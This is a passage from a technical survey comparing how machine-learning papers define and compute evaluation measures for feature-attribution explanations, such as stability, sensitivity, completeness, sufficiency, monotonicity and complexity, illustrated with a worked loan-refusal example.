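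The Lipschitz ratio has changed in the same way. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write that the input change should be too subtle to affect the prediction much, but their formula contains no such condition. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) restate the formula in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* and require both inputs to get the same label. They also want the ratio to be close to 1, whereas Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wrote that no single value is ideal and used the ratio only to compare methods.

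### Allowing for scale and for the model's behaviour

Doubling every score in an attribution doubles all three measures, even though the features keep the same order and proportions. Yeh and colleagues avoid this by rescaling each explanation to a length of 1. Agarwal and colleagues use percentage changes instead, in a measure they call relative input stability:

$$\mathrm{RIS}=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|_p}{\max\left(\left\|\dfrac{x-x'}{x}\right\|_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

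The formula divides separately for each feature inside the bars, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero when the inputs are very close. Percentages solve the problem of scale but give small scores a large influence. If the score for late payments rises from 0.10 to 0.11 and the score for years in the job rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the absolute changes are equal, but the first is 10 per cent and the second is 100 per cent. The least important feature can therefore dominate the result, and the formula is undefined when a feature's original score is zero.

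Agarwal and colleagues' second objection to the earlier measures was that a model can refuse two applicants with nearly identical files for different reasons. Suppose a model relies mainly on late payments when income is below 40,050 dollars and mainly on debt when it is above. An applicant with an income of 40,000 dollars and one with 40,100 are then refused for different reasons, so a correct explanation has to change between them. A neural network can do something similar by activating different neurons for the two files.

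Their relative representation stability therefore still measures the change in the explanation, but divides it by the change in the network's internal activations. A large change in the explanation then counts for less if the activations also changed a lot. When a model's internals are unavailable, relative output stability divides by the change in the raw output scores instead. All three measures have "stability" in their names, yet a higher value means a less stable explanation.

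In 2022 experiments on three datasets, including the records of 1,000 German bank clients, SmoothGrad gave the most stable explanations on the representation and output versions of the measure. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an input. This result reflects only how much the explanations changed. When the activations change a lot, a change from a correct explanation to a wrong one is penalized as lightly as a change between two correct ones.

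### Tests in which the explanation should change

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and co-authors altered the model instead of the input. They compared the explanation from a trained network $f$ with the explanation from a copy $f'$ of the same design with random weights:

$$\ell\big(\phi_f(x),\,\phi_{f'}(x)\big)$$

where $\ell$ is a distance between explanations. Subhash and colleagues call this quantity "model-parameter-sensitivity" and note that it should be large, unlike the sensitivities to input changes. If an explanation still blamed late payments after the bank had replaced every weight with a random number, it could not have depended on what the model had learned.

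Adebayo and co-authors randomised the weights all at once, one layer at a time, and cumulatively from the last layer to the first. They also trained the same kind of network on shuffled labels. According to Subhash and colleagues, SmoothGrad responded strongly to the shuffled labels, as it should, while some other gradient-based methods gave visually ambiguous results. One suspected cause is that certain methods mostly trace the edges in an image, which don't depend on what the network has learned.

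A constant explanation, which gives every input and every model the same scores, gets 0 on both kinds of sensitivity, which is the best possible result for max-sensitivity and the worst for the randomisation test. But random numbers drawn afresh each time would pass the randomisation test, so passing it is only a minimum requirement.

The result can also depend on a detail of presentation, such as whether the scores keep their signs. Yeh and colleagues randomised the last layer of an image network and correlated each method's pixel rankings before and after. With positive and negative scores kept apart, the correlations for five methods were between 0.10 and 0.18, and all five passed. Ignoring the signs raised the correlations for the four gradient-based methods to between 0.57 and 0.62.

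Whether an explanation should change also depends on what researchers alter. If they alter a setting of the explanation method, such as the amount of noise in SmoothGrad, Subhash and colleagues want the explanation to stay the same. If they alter a protected attribute such as gender, Dai and co-authors require the explanation to change about as much as the model's output. A small change in the explanation is then a fault if the output changed a lot.

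### "Sensitivity" as a requirement of faithfulness

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan used "sensitivity" in 2017 for two axioms, neither of which compares explanations. Sensitivity(a) requires a non-zero score for a feature if an input differs from the baseline only in that feature and the model gives the two different outputs. Sensitivity(b) requires a score of zero for any feature the model does not depend on. Both concern whether the scores describe the model correctly, so they belong with faithfulness, as does sensitivity-n, the condition on sums of scores.

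Gradients violate Sensitivity(a). Suppose a model's refusal score rises with debt up to 20,000 dollars and then stays level. An applicant owes 30,000 dollars, and the baseline is the same applicant with no debt. Debt accounts for the whole difference in score, but its gradient is zero because the score is level at 30,000 dollars. The gradient is also zero everywhere between 29,000 and 31,000 dollars, so the explanation has a max-sensitivity of 0 in that range. That is the best possible value, even though the explanation fails the axiom called "sensitivity".

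An-phi Nguyen and María Rodríguez Martínez turned a similar requirement into a count in 2020. Let $A_0$ be the set of features with a score of zero and $X_0$ the set of features on which the model does not depend. Their "non-sensitivity" is the number of features that belong to only one of the two sets:

$$|A_0 \,\triangle\, X_0|$$

If an attribution for the loan file gives 0.02 to the reference number, which the model ignores, and 0 to years in the job, which it uses, both features are errors and the non-sensitivity is 2. The count ignores the size of an error, so a score of 0.0001 for the reference number is as bad as 0.10. Because a low value is good, a paper can present low sensitivity and low non-sensitivity as two separate successes.

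| Name | What researchers vary or check | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Max-sensitivity | a small change to the input | small change in the explanation |
| Model-parameter sensitivity | random weights in the model | large change in the explanation |
| Hyperparameter sensitivity | the settings of the explanation method | small change in the explanation |
| Sensitivity(a) | one feature that changes the output | a non-zero score for it |
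| Sensitivity(b) | a feature that the model ignores | a score of zero for it |
| Non-sensitivity | mismatches between zero scores and ignored features | a low count |

### Other meanings of "stability"

LIME and many versions of SHAP draw random samples, so two runs on the same file can give different scores. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, use "stability" for how far the resulting order of features can be trusted. They run a method many times on one input and estimate the distribution of each feature's score. The distance between two such distributions $p$ and $q$ depends on how much they overlap:

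$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)}$$

The distance is 1 when the two do not overlap and 0 when they coincide. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top features for which every pair is at least some threshold distance apart.

In the loan case, suppose the scores from repeated runs are spread evenly between 0.08 and 0.12 for late payments, 0.04 and 0.08 for income, 0.01 and 0.05 for debt, and −0.01 and 0.03 for years in the job. The scores for late payments don't overlap with those of any other feature. The distance between income and debt is 0.86, and the distance between debt and years in the job is 0.67. With a threshold of 0.8, the order of the top three features is reliable and $k$ is 3.

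Conti and colleagues ran each method 50 times on 50 inputs from each of four datasets. For a random forest trained on heart-disease data, SHAP's $k$ was at least as high as LIME's on 74 per cent of the inputs, and LIME's was at least as high as SHAP's on 36 per cent. These runs don't measure how explanations respond to small input changes. For example, a plain gradient has no random component, so repeated runs agree exactly and any two different scores are fully separate, but the gradient may still change sharply between similar inputs.

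*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) uses "stability" to describe the prediction. Its stability rate is the probability that adding up to $r$ more features to the explanation, a rationale made up of selected features, leaves the model's prediction unchanged. With the average applicant as the baseline, keeping only late payments and income gives a repayment score of 0.46. Adding debt, years in the job or both gives a score between 0.42 and 0.45, so the bank refuses the loan every time and the rate is 1. The calculation uses only one explanation, which makes it closer to faithfulness tests that keep only the selected features.

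A single framework can contain several of these meanings. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) propose five tiers of evidence for judging explanation methods. They use "stability" for similar explanations of similar inputs, for language that different professions understand in the same way, and for reliability on new datasets. Their third tier includes the requirement that similar inputs get similar explanations. To argue that the iterative random forest, a method for finding interactions between features, meets this tier, they cite findings that stay the same across runs.

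### Four meanings of "consistency"

In their 2017 paper on SHAP, Lundberg and Lee define consistency as a condition on two models. Let $s$ and $s'$ be their outputs for the decision in question. If adding feature $i$ raises the second output by at least as much as the first, whatever other features are present, then $i$ must not get a lower score in the second model:

$$s'(x_{S\cup\{i\}})-s'(x_S)\ \ge\ s(x_{S\cup\{i\}})-s(x_S)\ \text{ for all } S \quad\Rightarrow\quad \phi'_i\ge\phi_i$$

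Suppose the bank revises its model so that each late payment lowers the repayment score by 0.07 instead of 0.05, and changes nothing else. A consistent method must not attribute less of the refusal to late payments than it did before.

In Co-12, Nauta and colleagues' list of twelve explanation qualities, a method is consistent if it is deterministic and gives identical explanations for models that behave identically. Exact Shapley values satisfy Lundberg and Lee's consistency condition, but estimates of them from random samples can differ between runs and so fail to be consistent in the Co-12 sense.

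Sanjoy Dasgupta, Nave Frost and Michal Moshkovitz gave the word a third meaning in 2022. They group the inputs that receive the same explanation and ask how often the model gives them the same output:

$$\Pr\big(f(x')=f(x)\ \big|\ \phi(x')=\phi(x)\big)$$

with $f$ now standing for the decision. If 40 applicants receive the explanation "late payments and income" and the bank refuses 36 of them, the consistency for a refused applicant in that group is 0.9. Dasgupta and co-authors treat this as a part of faithfulness.

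A method that always returns the same explanation satisfies Lundberg and Lee's condition, because its scores never fall, and is perfectly repeatable. It scores poorly under the third definition, because approved and refused applicants all share one explanation. But the third definition can also reward a useless explanation, since one that only repeated each applicant's unique reference number would score 1.

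Other researchers use "consistency" to mean robustness. Conti and colleagues cite work by Butt and co-authors that measures consistency in feature scores across perturbed copies of an input. Co-12 calls that quality "continuity" and lists it separately from "consistency". *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) also separates the two when it classifies measures. The earlier reviews it compares show little agreement on categories. One sorts measures under "reliability" and "consistency", and another has separate headings for "fragility" and "stability".

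### Why robustness needs a faithfulness score beside it

If the bank gave every applicant the explanation "late payments", the explanation's max-sensitivity, average sensitivity and Lipschitz ratio would all be 0. Yeh and colleagues identify a constant explanation as the best under max-sensitivity, which means a method can improve its robustness score by making its explanations depend less on the input. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) also warns against using sensitivity as the only measure.

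At the other extreme, when a model's output changes sharply between similar inputs, a faithful explanation has to change sharply too. Under the bank's rule, a customer with three late payments is refused a loan at an income of 44,950 dollars and approved at 45,050. Income explains the refusal in the first case and the approval in the second, so an explanation that hardly differed between them would be robust but wrong.

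*Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* reports relatively high sensitivity for Greedy-AS, a method it introduces, and suggests that the model may be the cause. This is plausible, but anyone could defend an unstable method the same way. Telling whether the model or the method is responsible requires comparing changes in the explanations with changes in the model.

Yeh and colleagues provide one. Let $A$ be the largest average shift in the output changes that an explanation predicts when the input moves by up to $r$. Let $B$ and $B'$ be the corresponding largest average shifts in the model's output around the original input and around its perturbed version. If $A$ exceeds $B+B'$, then

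$$\max_{\|u\|\le r}\mathrm{INFD}(\phi,x+u)\ \ge\ \left(\frac{A-B-B'}{2}\right)^2$$

where INFD is infidelity, the squared error of the explanation's predictions. With $A=0.10$ and $B=B'=0.02$, infidelity must reach at least 0.0009 somewhere within the radius. An explanation that changes much more than its model is therefore unfaithful at some nearby input. The reverse does not follow, because a constant explanation has $A=0$ and can still be wrong everywhere.

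How robust an explanation should be depends partly on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine an image classifier that relies on both the object and background noise, which affects only some inputs. Someone debugging the classifier needs to see the noise, but someone who wants to learn about the objects needs the features that the model uses steadily. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that this second person's explanation may have to be even more robust than the model. Such an explanation deliberately leaves out part of what the model does, so it should score lower on a strict test of faithfulness.

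### When smoothing improves both

Yeh and colleagues also show that the two properties need not conflict. They replace the explanation of $x$ with a weighted average of the explanations of inputs around it:

$$\phi_k(x)=\int \phi(z)\,k(x,z)\,dz$$

where the kernel $k$ sets the weights. SmoothGrad is the version with gradients and Gaussian weights. An example with two features, $a$ and $b$, shows why averaging can help. Their function rises in steps that depend alternately on $a$ and $b$. At $(20,\,11.9)$ the gradient is $(1,0)$, as if $b$ were irrelevant, and at $(20,\,12.1)$ it is $(0,1)$. Yet raising $b$ from 11.9 to 15.9 raises the output from 16 to 18. Averaged over a wide area, the gradient is close to $(0.5,\,0.5)$, which barely changes between the two points and correctly predicts a rise of 2.

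They prove that the max-sensitivity of the smoothed explanation is never higher than the weighted average of the original max-sensitivities nearby. For infidelity, the guarantee has conditions:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi_k,x)\ \le\ \frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}\int \mathrm{INFD}(\phi,z)\,k(x,z)\,dz$$

$C_1$ is small when the model's response to perturbations varies little across the neighbourhood relative to the size of the explanation's errors. $C_2$ is small when errors at different points have opposite signs and cancel out. Smoothing is guaranteed to help only if the fraction is below 1. With $C_1=0.04$, the fraction is 0.83 if $C_2=0.5$ but 1.17 if $C_2=0.7$, so improvement is guaranteed only in the first case. Yeh and colleagues state the condition as $C_1\le 1/\sqrt2$, which is too weak, because the denominator is positive only if $C_1<1/4$ and a squared error cannot have a negative upper bound.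 The improvement is measured against the average infidelity near $x$, which they say is usually very close to the infidelity at $x$ itself.

In Yeh and colleagues' 2019 experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, SmoothGrad reduced the max-sensitivity of gradients from 0.86 to 0.23 and their infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. They write that smoothing improved both measures for every method and dataset, although their table contains two ties. The two measures still conflicted on ImageNet photographs, where the explanation they built to minimise infidelity had the lowest infidelity (0.04) but the highest max-sensitivity (1.33).

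The amount of smoothing also affects sensitivity scores. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the Lipschitz constant of SmoothGrad is at most $\nabla f_{\max}/(2\sigma)$, where $\nabla f_{\max}$ is the model's steepest gradient and $\sigma$ is the width of the smoothing. Doubling the width halves the bound, which approaches zero, the value for a constant explanation, as the width grows. When Yeh and colleagues widened the smoothing radius on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0, max-sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity fell at first and then rose. Choosing the radius by max-sensitivity alone would therefore have selected 2.0, even though a smaller radius had lower infidelity.

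## What do completeness, sufficiency, monotonicity and complexity mean in different papers?

The scores in the loan attribution (0.10, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01) add up to 0.20, which is the difference between the applicant's refusal score (0.58) and the average applicant's (0.38). Several popular methods guarantee this equality, and researchers have given it at least five names. One of them, "completeness", also refers to quantities unrelated to sums. "Sufficiency", "monotonicity" and "complexity" are just as ambiguous.

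### Five names for one sum

Additivity to the output difference requires that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\phi_i = s(x)-s(x_0)$$

where $K$ is the number of features and $x_0$ is the baseline. Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan call this "completeness". Their method, integrated gradients, which they introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and accumulates the gradient on the way:

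$$\phi_i=(x_i-x_{0,i})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\big(x_0+\alpha(x-x_0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Over each short step along the line, the output changes by the sum of each feature's gradient times the distance that feature moves. If the model has no sudden jumps, these changes add up to $s(x)-s(x_0)$.

In the same year, Avanti Shrikumar and co-authors published DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation at the baseline. They call the same equation "summation-to-delta". Even with the same equation, two papers can divide up different totals, because many classifiers compute a raw score and then convert it into a probability. If the raw score is the log-odds, it is 0.32 for the applicant and −0.49 for the average applicant. An explanation of the raw score must then add up to 0.81, and an explanation of the probability to 0.20.

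"Efficiency" comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its members with nothing left over:

$$\sum_i\phi_i=v(\text{all})-v(\varnothing)$$

For a model, $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are known. If the researcher sets unknown features to the baseline, $v(\varnothing)=s(x_0)$ and efficiency is the same as additivity. But many researchers instead average the output over other customers' values for those features, and this average can differ from the output for an average customer. Suppose half of a bank's customers have no late payments and half have two, and a model gives a refusal score of 0.30 for zero or one late payment and 0.70 for two. The average customer has one late payment and scores 0.30, but the average score is 0.50. For a customer with two late payments, the attributions must sum to 0.40 if the starting point is the average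 customer's score and 0.20 if it is the average score.

"Local accuracy" is Lundberg and Lee's term in their paper on SHAP. They treat an attribution as a small surrogate model in which $x'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and require that

$$s(x)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i x'_i.$$

This matches additivity if $\phi_0$ equals $s(x_0)$ and missing features get a score of zero, a condition they call "missingness". If $\phi_0$ could take any value, a surrogate with $\phi_0=0.50$ and scores adding up to 0.08 would also reproduce the applicant's 0.58.

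Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and works backwards through a network. At each neuron, it splits the neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 0.4, they get 0.3 and 0.1. The total therefore stays the same from layer to layer, which is the "conservation" requirement:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(l)}=s(x)\quad\text{for every layer } l$$

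Subhash and colleagues note that this reduces to additivity if the output at the baseline is zero. In the loan case that output is 0.38, so LRP would have to distribute the full 0.58, including the 0.38 that the average applicant also gets.

| Name | Method | The scores add up to | Same as additivity if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | integrated gradients | $s(x)-s(x_0)$ | always |
| Summation-to-delta | DeepLIFT | $s(x)-s(x_0)$ | always |
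| Efficiency | Shapley values | $v(\text{all})-v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\varnothing)=s(x_0)$ |
| Local accuracy | SHAP | $s(x)-\phi_0$ | $\phi_0=s(x_0)$ and missing features score zero |
| Conservation | LRP | $s(x)$ | $s(x_0)=0$ |

### From one total to every subset

Additivity constrains only the sum of the scores. Suppose someone reverses the loan attribution, giving 0.01 to late payments, 0.03 to income, 0.06 to debt and 0.10 to years in the job. The scores still add up to 0.20, although they rank the features in exactly the wrong order.

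Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a stricter condition, sensitivity-$n$, which applies the same requirement to every set of $n$ features:

$$\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i=s(x)-s(x_{S^c})\quad\text{for every } S \text{ with } |S|=n$$

With $n=K$, this is additivity. With $n=1$, each score must equal the drop in the output when only that feature returns to the baseline, and the reversed attribution fails this test. Subhash and colleagues describe summation-to-delta as the case of subsets of size 1, but their formula for it sums all $K$ scores, so it is the case of size $K$.

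The correct loan attribution satisfies sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$ because the features act independently. No attribution can do this for a model whose features interact. Suppose a model has only two features, late payments and income, and adds 0.16 to the refusal score only if both are unfavourable. Resetting either one removes the whole 0.16, so sensitivity-1 requires a score of 0.16 for each, or 0.32 in total. But resetting both also removes only 0.16, so sensitivity-2 requires a total of 0.16.

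Subhash and colleagues say the condition holds only if the model is locally linear around the input and the baseline. This is slightly too strict, because the equation uses only two values of each feature. The effect of debt may follow any curve between those two values as long as it does not depend on the other features. Subhash and colleagues also suggest measuring infidelity by deviations from sensitivity-$n$. However, in the example with two features, even the best attribution would deviate, so a deviation does not prove that an explanation is bad.

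### "Completeness" without a sum

Chih-Kuan Yeh, the first author of the paper on infidelity, also worked on explanations made of concepts, such as "financial strain", that a model may derive from several features. In a second 2019 paper, he and his co-authors defined "completeness" as the share of the model's accuracy that the concepts recover. In Subhash and colleagues' version, it is

$$\frac{\sup_h \Pr[\,h(c(x))=y\,]-a_r}{\Pr[\,f(x)=y\,]-a_r}$$

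where $c(x)$ contains the concept scores, $y$ is the true outcome, $f$ is the model's decision and $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. The symbol $\sup_h$ means that $h$ is the best possible predictor that uses only the concepts. If the bank's model is right about 80 per cent of customers, the best predictor from concepts is right about 74 per cent, and guessing is right half the time, completeness is 0.24/0.30 = 0.80.

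This formula compares only accuracies. Two predictors that are each right 80 per cent of the time have a completeness of 1, even if they make their mistakes on different customers and so disagree about 40 per cent of all customers. Subhash and colleagues rename the quantity "concept-faithfulness" to avoid confusion with additivity. The new name is also misleading, because concepts can score perfectly without reproducing the model's decisions.

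Nauta and colleagues' Co-12 list includes "output-completeness", meaning how much of the model's behaviour an explanation covers. The bank's rule about late payments and income agrees with the model on 93 per cent of past applications, so it covers most of the behaviour. Additivity does not apply to the rule because it has no scores to add up.

Under Gilpin and her co-authors' definition, accuracy of description, the reversed attribution is badly incomplete, even though its scores have the right sum, and a printout of every weight in the model would be as complete as possible, even though no customer could use it. (Researchers who study circuits inside language models have yet another meaning.)

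Reviews disagree about where completeness belongs. Dembinsky and colleagues compare 30 of them in a table. Two of these, by Zhou and co-authors and by Lopes and co-authors, put completeness under fidelity, together with soundness. Co-12 lists it separately from "correctness". Dembinsky and colleagues' own seven categories include "coverage" and "fidelity" but not "completeness".

### Sufficient for this applicant or for everyone like her?

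DeYoung and colleagues' "sufficiency" is the sufficiency gap, which is 0.04 for the rationale of late payments and income. A low value is good. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, use the same word for a probability that should be high. They look at the other inputs to which an explanation applies and ask how many get the same prediction. *DISCRET* (2024), which introduces a way to explain estimates of treatment effects, gives the formula as

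$$\text{Sufficiency}(x)=\Pr_{x'\in S_x}\big(f(x')=f(x)\big)$$

where $S_x$ is the set of inputs that satisfy the explanation of $x$. Their other measure, consistency, has the same form but includes only the inputs that received the same explanation.

Suppose the 40 applicants with a consistency of 0.9 all received the bank's rule about late payments and income as their explanation. The bank refused 36 of them. It also refused 12 of another 20 applicants who satisfy the rule but received a different explanation, such as high debt. For a refused applicant who received the rule, sufficiency is then (36 + 12)/(40 + 20) = 0.8.

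The two kinds of sufficiency treat the unnamed features differently. To compute the gap for the shorter explanation, "three late payments", a researcher replaces the applicant's income, debt and time in the job with average values. Her refusal score falls from 0.58 to 0.48, still above the bank's refusal threshold of 0.45. Dasgupta and colleagues would instead look at all the customers with three late payments, including rich ones without debts. If the bank refused only half of them, sufficiency would be 0.5. The explanation would preserve this applicant's refusal in the removal test, but it would predict other customers' results no better than chance.

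In 2020, Wang and co-authors added a version that Subhash and colleagues call "sufficiency-ordering". It equals the insertion curve's average minus the output at the baseline, and here a high value is good. For the correct loan attribution, it is 0.51 − 0.38 = 0.13.

Some papers report a measure named only "sufficiency", which doesn't show which kind they mean. In *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025) tested ways to stop attackers from using explanations to infer a person's sex, race or age. They report "Sufficiency", which they describe as the extent to which two data points with the same explanation can be expected to get the same prediction. This is Dasgupta and colleagues' sense of the term, although the wording is closer to what Dasgupta and colleagues call consistency than to what they call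 sufficiency.

Allana and colleagues define sufficiency so that higher values are better. When they added noise to SmoothGrad's explanations, sufficiency fell on a census dataset and a hospital dataset, while their two other faithfulness measures stayed stable. A reader who knew only DeYoung and colleagues' definition, under which lower values are better, would mistake this drop for an improvement.

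Another difficulty is deciding when two explanations are the same. Checking whether a customer satisfies a rule is easy, and *DISCRET* reports sufficiency only for methods that produce rules. Allana and colleagues computed sufficiency for attributions from SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. These attributions are lists of decimal scores, which are almost never identical, so the result depends on how similar two lists must be to count as the same. Dasgupta and colleagues warn that faithfulness can become impossible to verify when there are too many different explanations.

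### Monotonicity as a test and as a correlation

AIX360 is an IBM toolkit of explanation methods. Vijay Arya and co-authors describe its "monotonicity" test in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019). The test starts from the baseline and gives the features with positive scores their real values one at a time, in increasing order of importance. The explanation passes if the probability of the predicted class never falls along the way. (The toolkit's own documentation for AIX360 speaks of adding each attribute, without restricting the test to positive scores.)

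Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, define monotonicity as a rank correlation:

$$\rho_S\big(|\phi|,\,e\big),\qquad e_i=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(s(x),\,s(x\text{ with feature }i\text{ redrawn})\big)\big]$$

Here $e_i$ is the expected error in the prediction when the value of feature $i$ is unknown, $\ell$ is a measure of error, and $\rho_S$ is Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

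The reversed loan attribution passes the AIX360 test. It ranks late payments as the least important feature, so the test adds them first, which raises the refusal score from 0.38 to 0.48. Adding income, debt and years in the job then raises it to 0.54, 0.57 and 0.58. Every feature in this model raises the refusal score, so any order would pass. For Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez's version, we assume that the average is the only other value a feature can take and that $\ell$ is the squared error. The errors are then 0.0100 for late payments, 0.0036 for income, 0.0009 for debt and 0.0001 for years in the job. These errors rank the features in the opposite order to the attribution, so its monotonicity is −1, the lowest possible value.

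Subhash and colleagues lose this difference when they translate the AIX360 test into their own notation. Their formula keeps one feature at a time, sets the rest to the baseline and correlates the resulting outputs with the scores. The reversed attribution gets a correlation of −0.96, although it passes the test as Arya and co-authors describe it. The beexai library also adds features from least to most important, but it reports the share of steps at which the gain is at least as large as the previous one.

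| "Monotonicity" | Correct attribution | Reversed attribution |
|---|---|---|
| AIX360 | pass | pass |
| Subhash and colleagues' formula for the AIX360 test | 1 | −0.96 |
| Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez | 1 | −1 |
| beexai | 1 | 0 |

*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) uses both original versions of monotonicity and labels them "Monotonicity Arya" and "Monotonicity Nguyen", so readers can tell which score is which. However, it also says that Nguyen's version "follows the same idea" as Arya's. This is hard to accept because the same attribution can pass Arya's test in AIX360 and get the worst possible correlation in Nguyen's.

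*Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) gives a more puzzling definition. It compares two inputs, one at least as large as the other in every feature, and requires that resetting a set of features lower the output for the larger input by at least as much as for the smaller one. The paper lists this under faithfulness, but the formula contains only the model and the inputs. An explanation could affect the result only by determining which features to reset, and the formula does not include that step.

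An attribution can satisfy additivity and still score poorly on the rank correlation. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tested several methods on a function with a known formula:

$$f(x)=\tfrac{2}{3}e^{x_0+x_1}-x_3\sin x_2+x_2$$

Plain gradients had a monotonicity of 0.99 and integrated gradients 0.59. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives about 0.23 to $x_0$, 0.30 to $x_2$ and −0.27 to $x_3$. The last two scores nearly cancel out, but both are larger than the score of $x_0$ in absolute value. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez call this ranking incorrect, because not knowing $x_0$ would make the prediction more uncertain. But integrated gradients divides up the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, so its low monotonicity may come as much from measuring something different as from a mistake.

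### Complexity

Dembinsky and colleagues include a table of reviews that sort measures of an explanation's size under "complexity", "simplicity", "compactness" or "sparsity", and they use "parsimony" themselves. Most of these words refer to similar ideas, so the names are a smaller problem than the formulas, which can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez use "complexity" for the number of non-zero scores. Bhatt and colleagues compute the entropy of each feature's share of the total:

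$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j|\phi_j|}$$

Entropy is 0 when one feature has the whole total and highest when all features have equal shares. Prasad Chalasani and co-authors instead applied the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income. With the shares in increasing order, $p_{(1)}\le\dots\le p_{(K)}$, it is

$$G=1-2\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_{(k)}\,\frac{K-k+\tfrac12}{K}.$$

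A high Gini index means that a few features have most of the total attribution, so for this measure a high value indicates a simple explanation.

Suppose two methods explain the same refusal. Method A gives 0.17 to late payments and 0.01 to each of the other three features. Method B gives 0.10 each to late payments and income and zero to the other two. A's shares of the total are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, so its entropy is 0.14 + 3 × 0.15 = 0.59. B has two shares of 0.5, so its entropy is $\ln 2$, or 0.69.

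| Measure | Method A | Method B | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero scores | 4 | 2 | B |
| Scores above 0.05 | 1 | 2 | A |
| Entropy | 0.59 | 0.69 | A |
| Gini index | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |

B has the lower count only because the count includes A's three tiny scores, and a threshold of 0.05 reverses the result. The Gini index depends on the number of features, so its values are not comparable between datasets with different numbers of features. If the bank adds a reference number to the file and its score in B is zero, B's index rises from 0.50 to 0.60, although the same two features have non-zero scores. Entropy and the count of non-zero scores do not change.

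None of these measures uses the model. Effective complexity, which Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez introduced, does. It is the smallest number of top features that a researcher must hold fixed to keep the expected error below a tolerance $\epsilon$ while the other features vary:

$$k^*=\min\big\{k:\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(s(x),\,s(x\text{ with only the top }k\text{ features fixed})\big)\big]<\epsilon\big\}$$

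Assume again that the average is the only alternative value, and let the tolerance be a squared error of 0.002. The correct loan attribution ranks late payments and income highest. With these two features fixed, the prediction can change by at most 0.04, which gives a squared error of at most 0.0016, so $k^*$ is 2. The reversed attribution ranks late payments last. The error is at least 0.01 until late payments are also fixed, so $k^*$ is 4.

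Both attributions contain the same four numbers, so they have the same entropy, Gini index and count. Their effective complexity differs because one ranking is wrong, so effective complexity partly measures faithfulness. It also depends on the tolerance. With $\epsilon=0.02$, the correct attribution would need only one feature.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez illustrate the difference with a news excerpt that a network had to classify by topic. Plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients all gave non-zero scores to 25 words, but their effective complexities were 17, 13 and 6 respectively. When they kept the 6 top words from integrated gradients and replaced the rest at random, the network predicted the original topic for 76 per cent of the altered texts. Keeping the 17 top words from plain gradients gave 77 per cent. These results support the idea that 6 words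 were enough, but they come from only one excerpt.

Researchers measure the complexity of rules by counting their parts. Lakkaraju and co-authors count the rules in a set, the conditions in the longest rule and the conditions in all the rules, among other things. Five rules with one condition each are more complex than a single rule with six conditions by the first measure, but simpler by the other two. The unit being counted can also be unclear. Subhash and colleagues first treat "age ≥ 50" as one predicate, but later count the feature, the operator and the value separately. The bank's rule about late payments and income has two predicates by the first count and six by the second.

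All these formulas are proxies for the effort of a human reader, and there is little evidence that they track it. Subhash and colleagues claim that the burden of reading an explanation significantly affects its usefulness, citing studies with people by Narayanan and co-authors (2018) and Lage and co-authors (2019). Narayanan and co-authors counted lines, terms and repeated terms, much as Lakkaraju and co-authors did, but also counted "cognitive chunks", the distinct concepts that a reader has to keep in mind. The case for using counts is therefore stronger for rules than for attributions. Subhash and colleagues describe entropy only as convenient to compute, and say it may or may not match how people think about complexity.

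The right measure for attributions may also depend on the task. A customer who wants to know the main reason for her refusal will probably find A's explanation easier, since it has one dominant score. A loan officer who has to check every contributing item has four to check with A and two with B. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez offer their measures as a guide to choosing a method for a given task and selecting explanations for a user study, but not as a replacement for such studies.

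## Why can two scores with the same name not be compared?

A score depends on the measure's formula and on settings the formula does not specify, such as how many features a test removes and what replaces them. Two papers can use the same formula under the same name and still reach opposite conclusions about which explanation is better because their settings differ.

### Two explanations of one refusal

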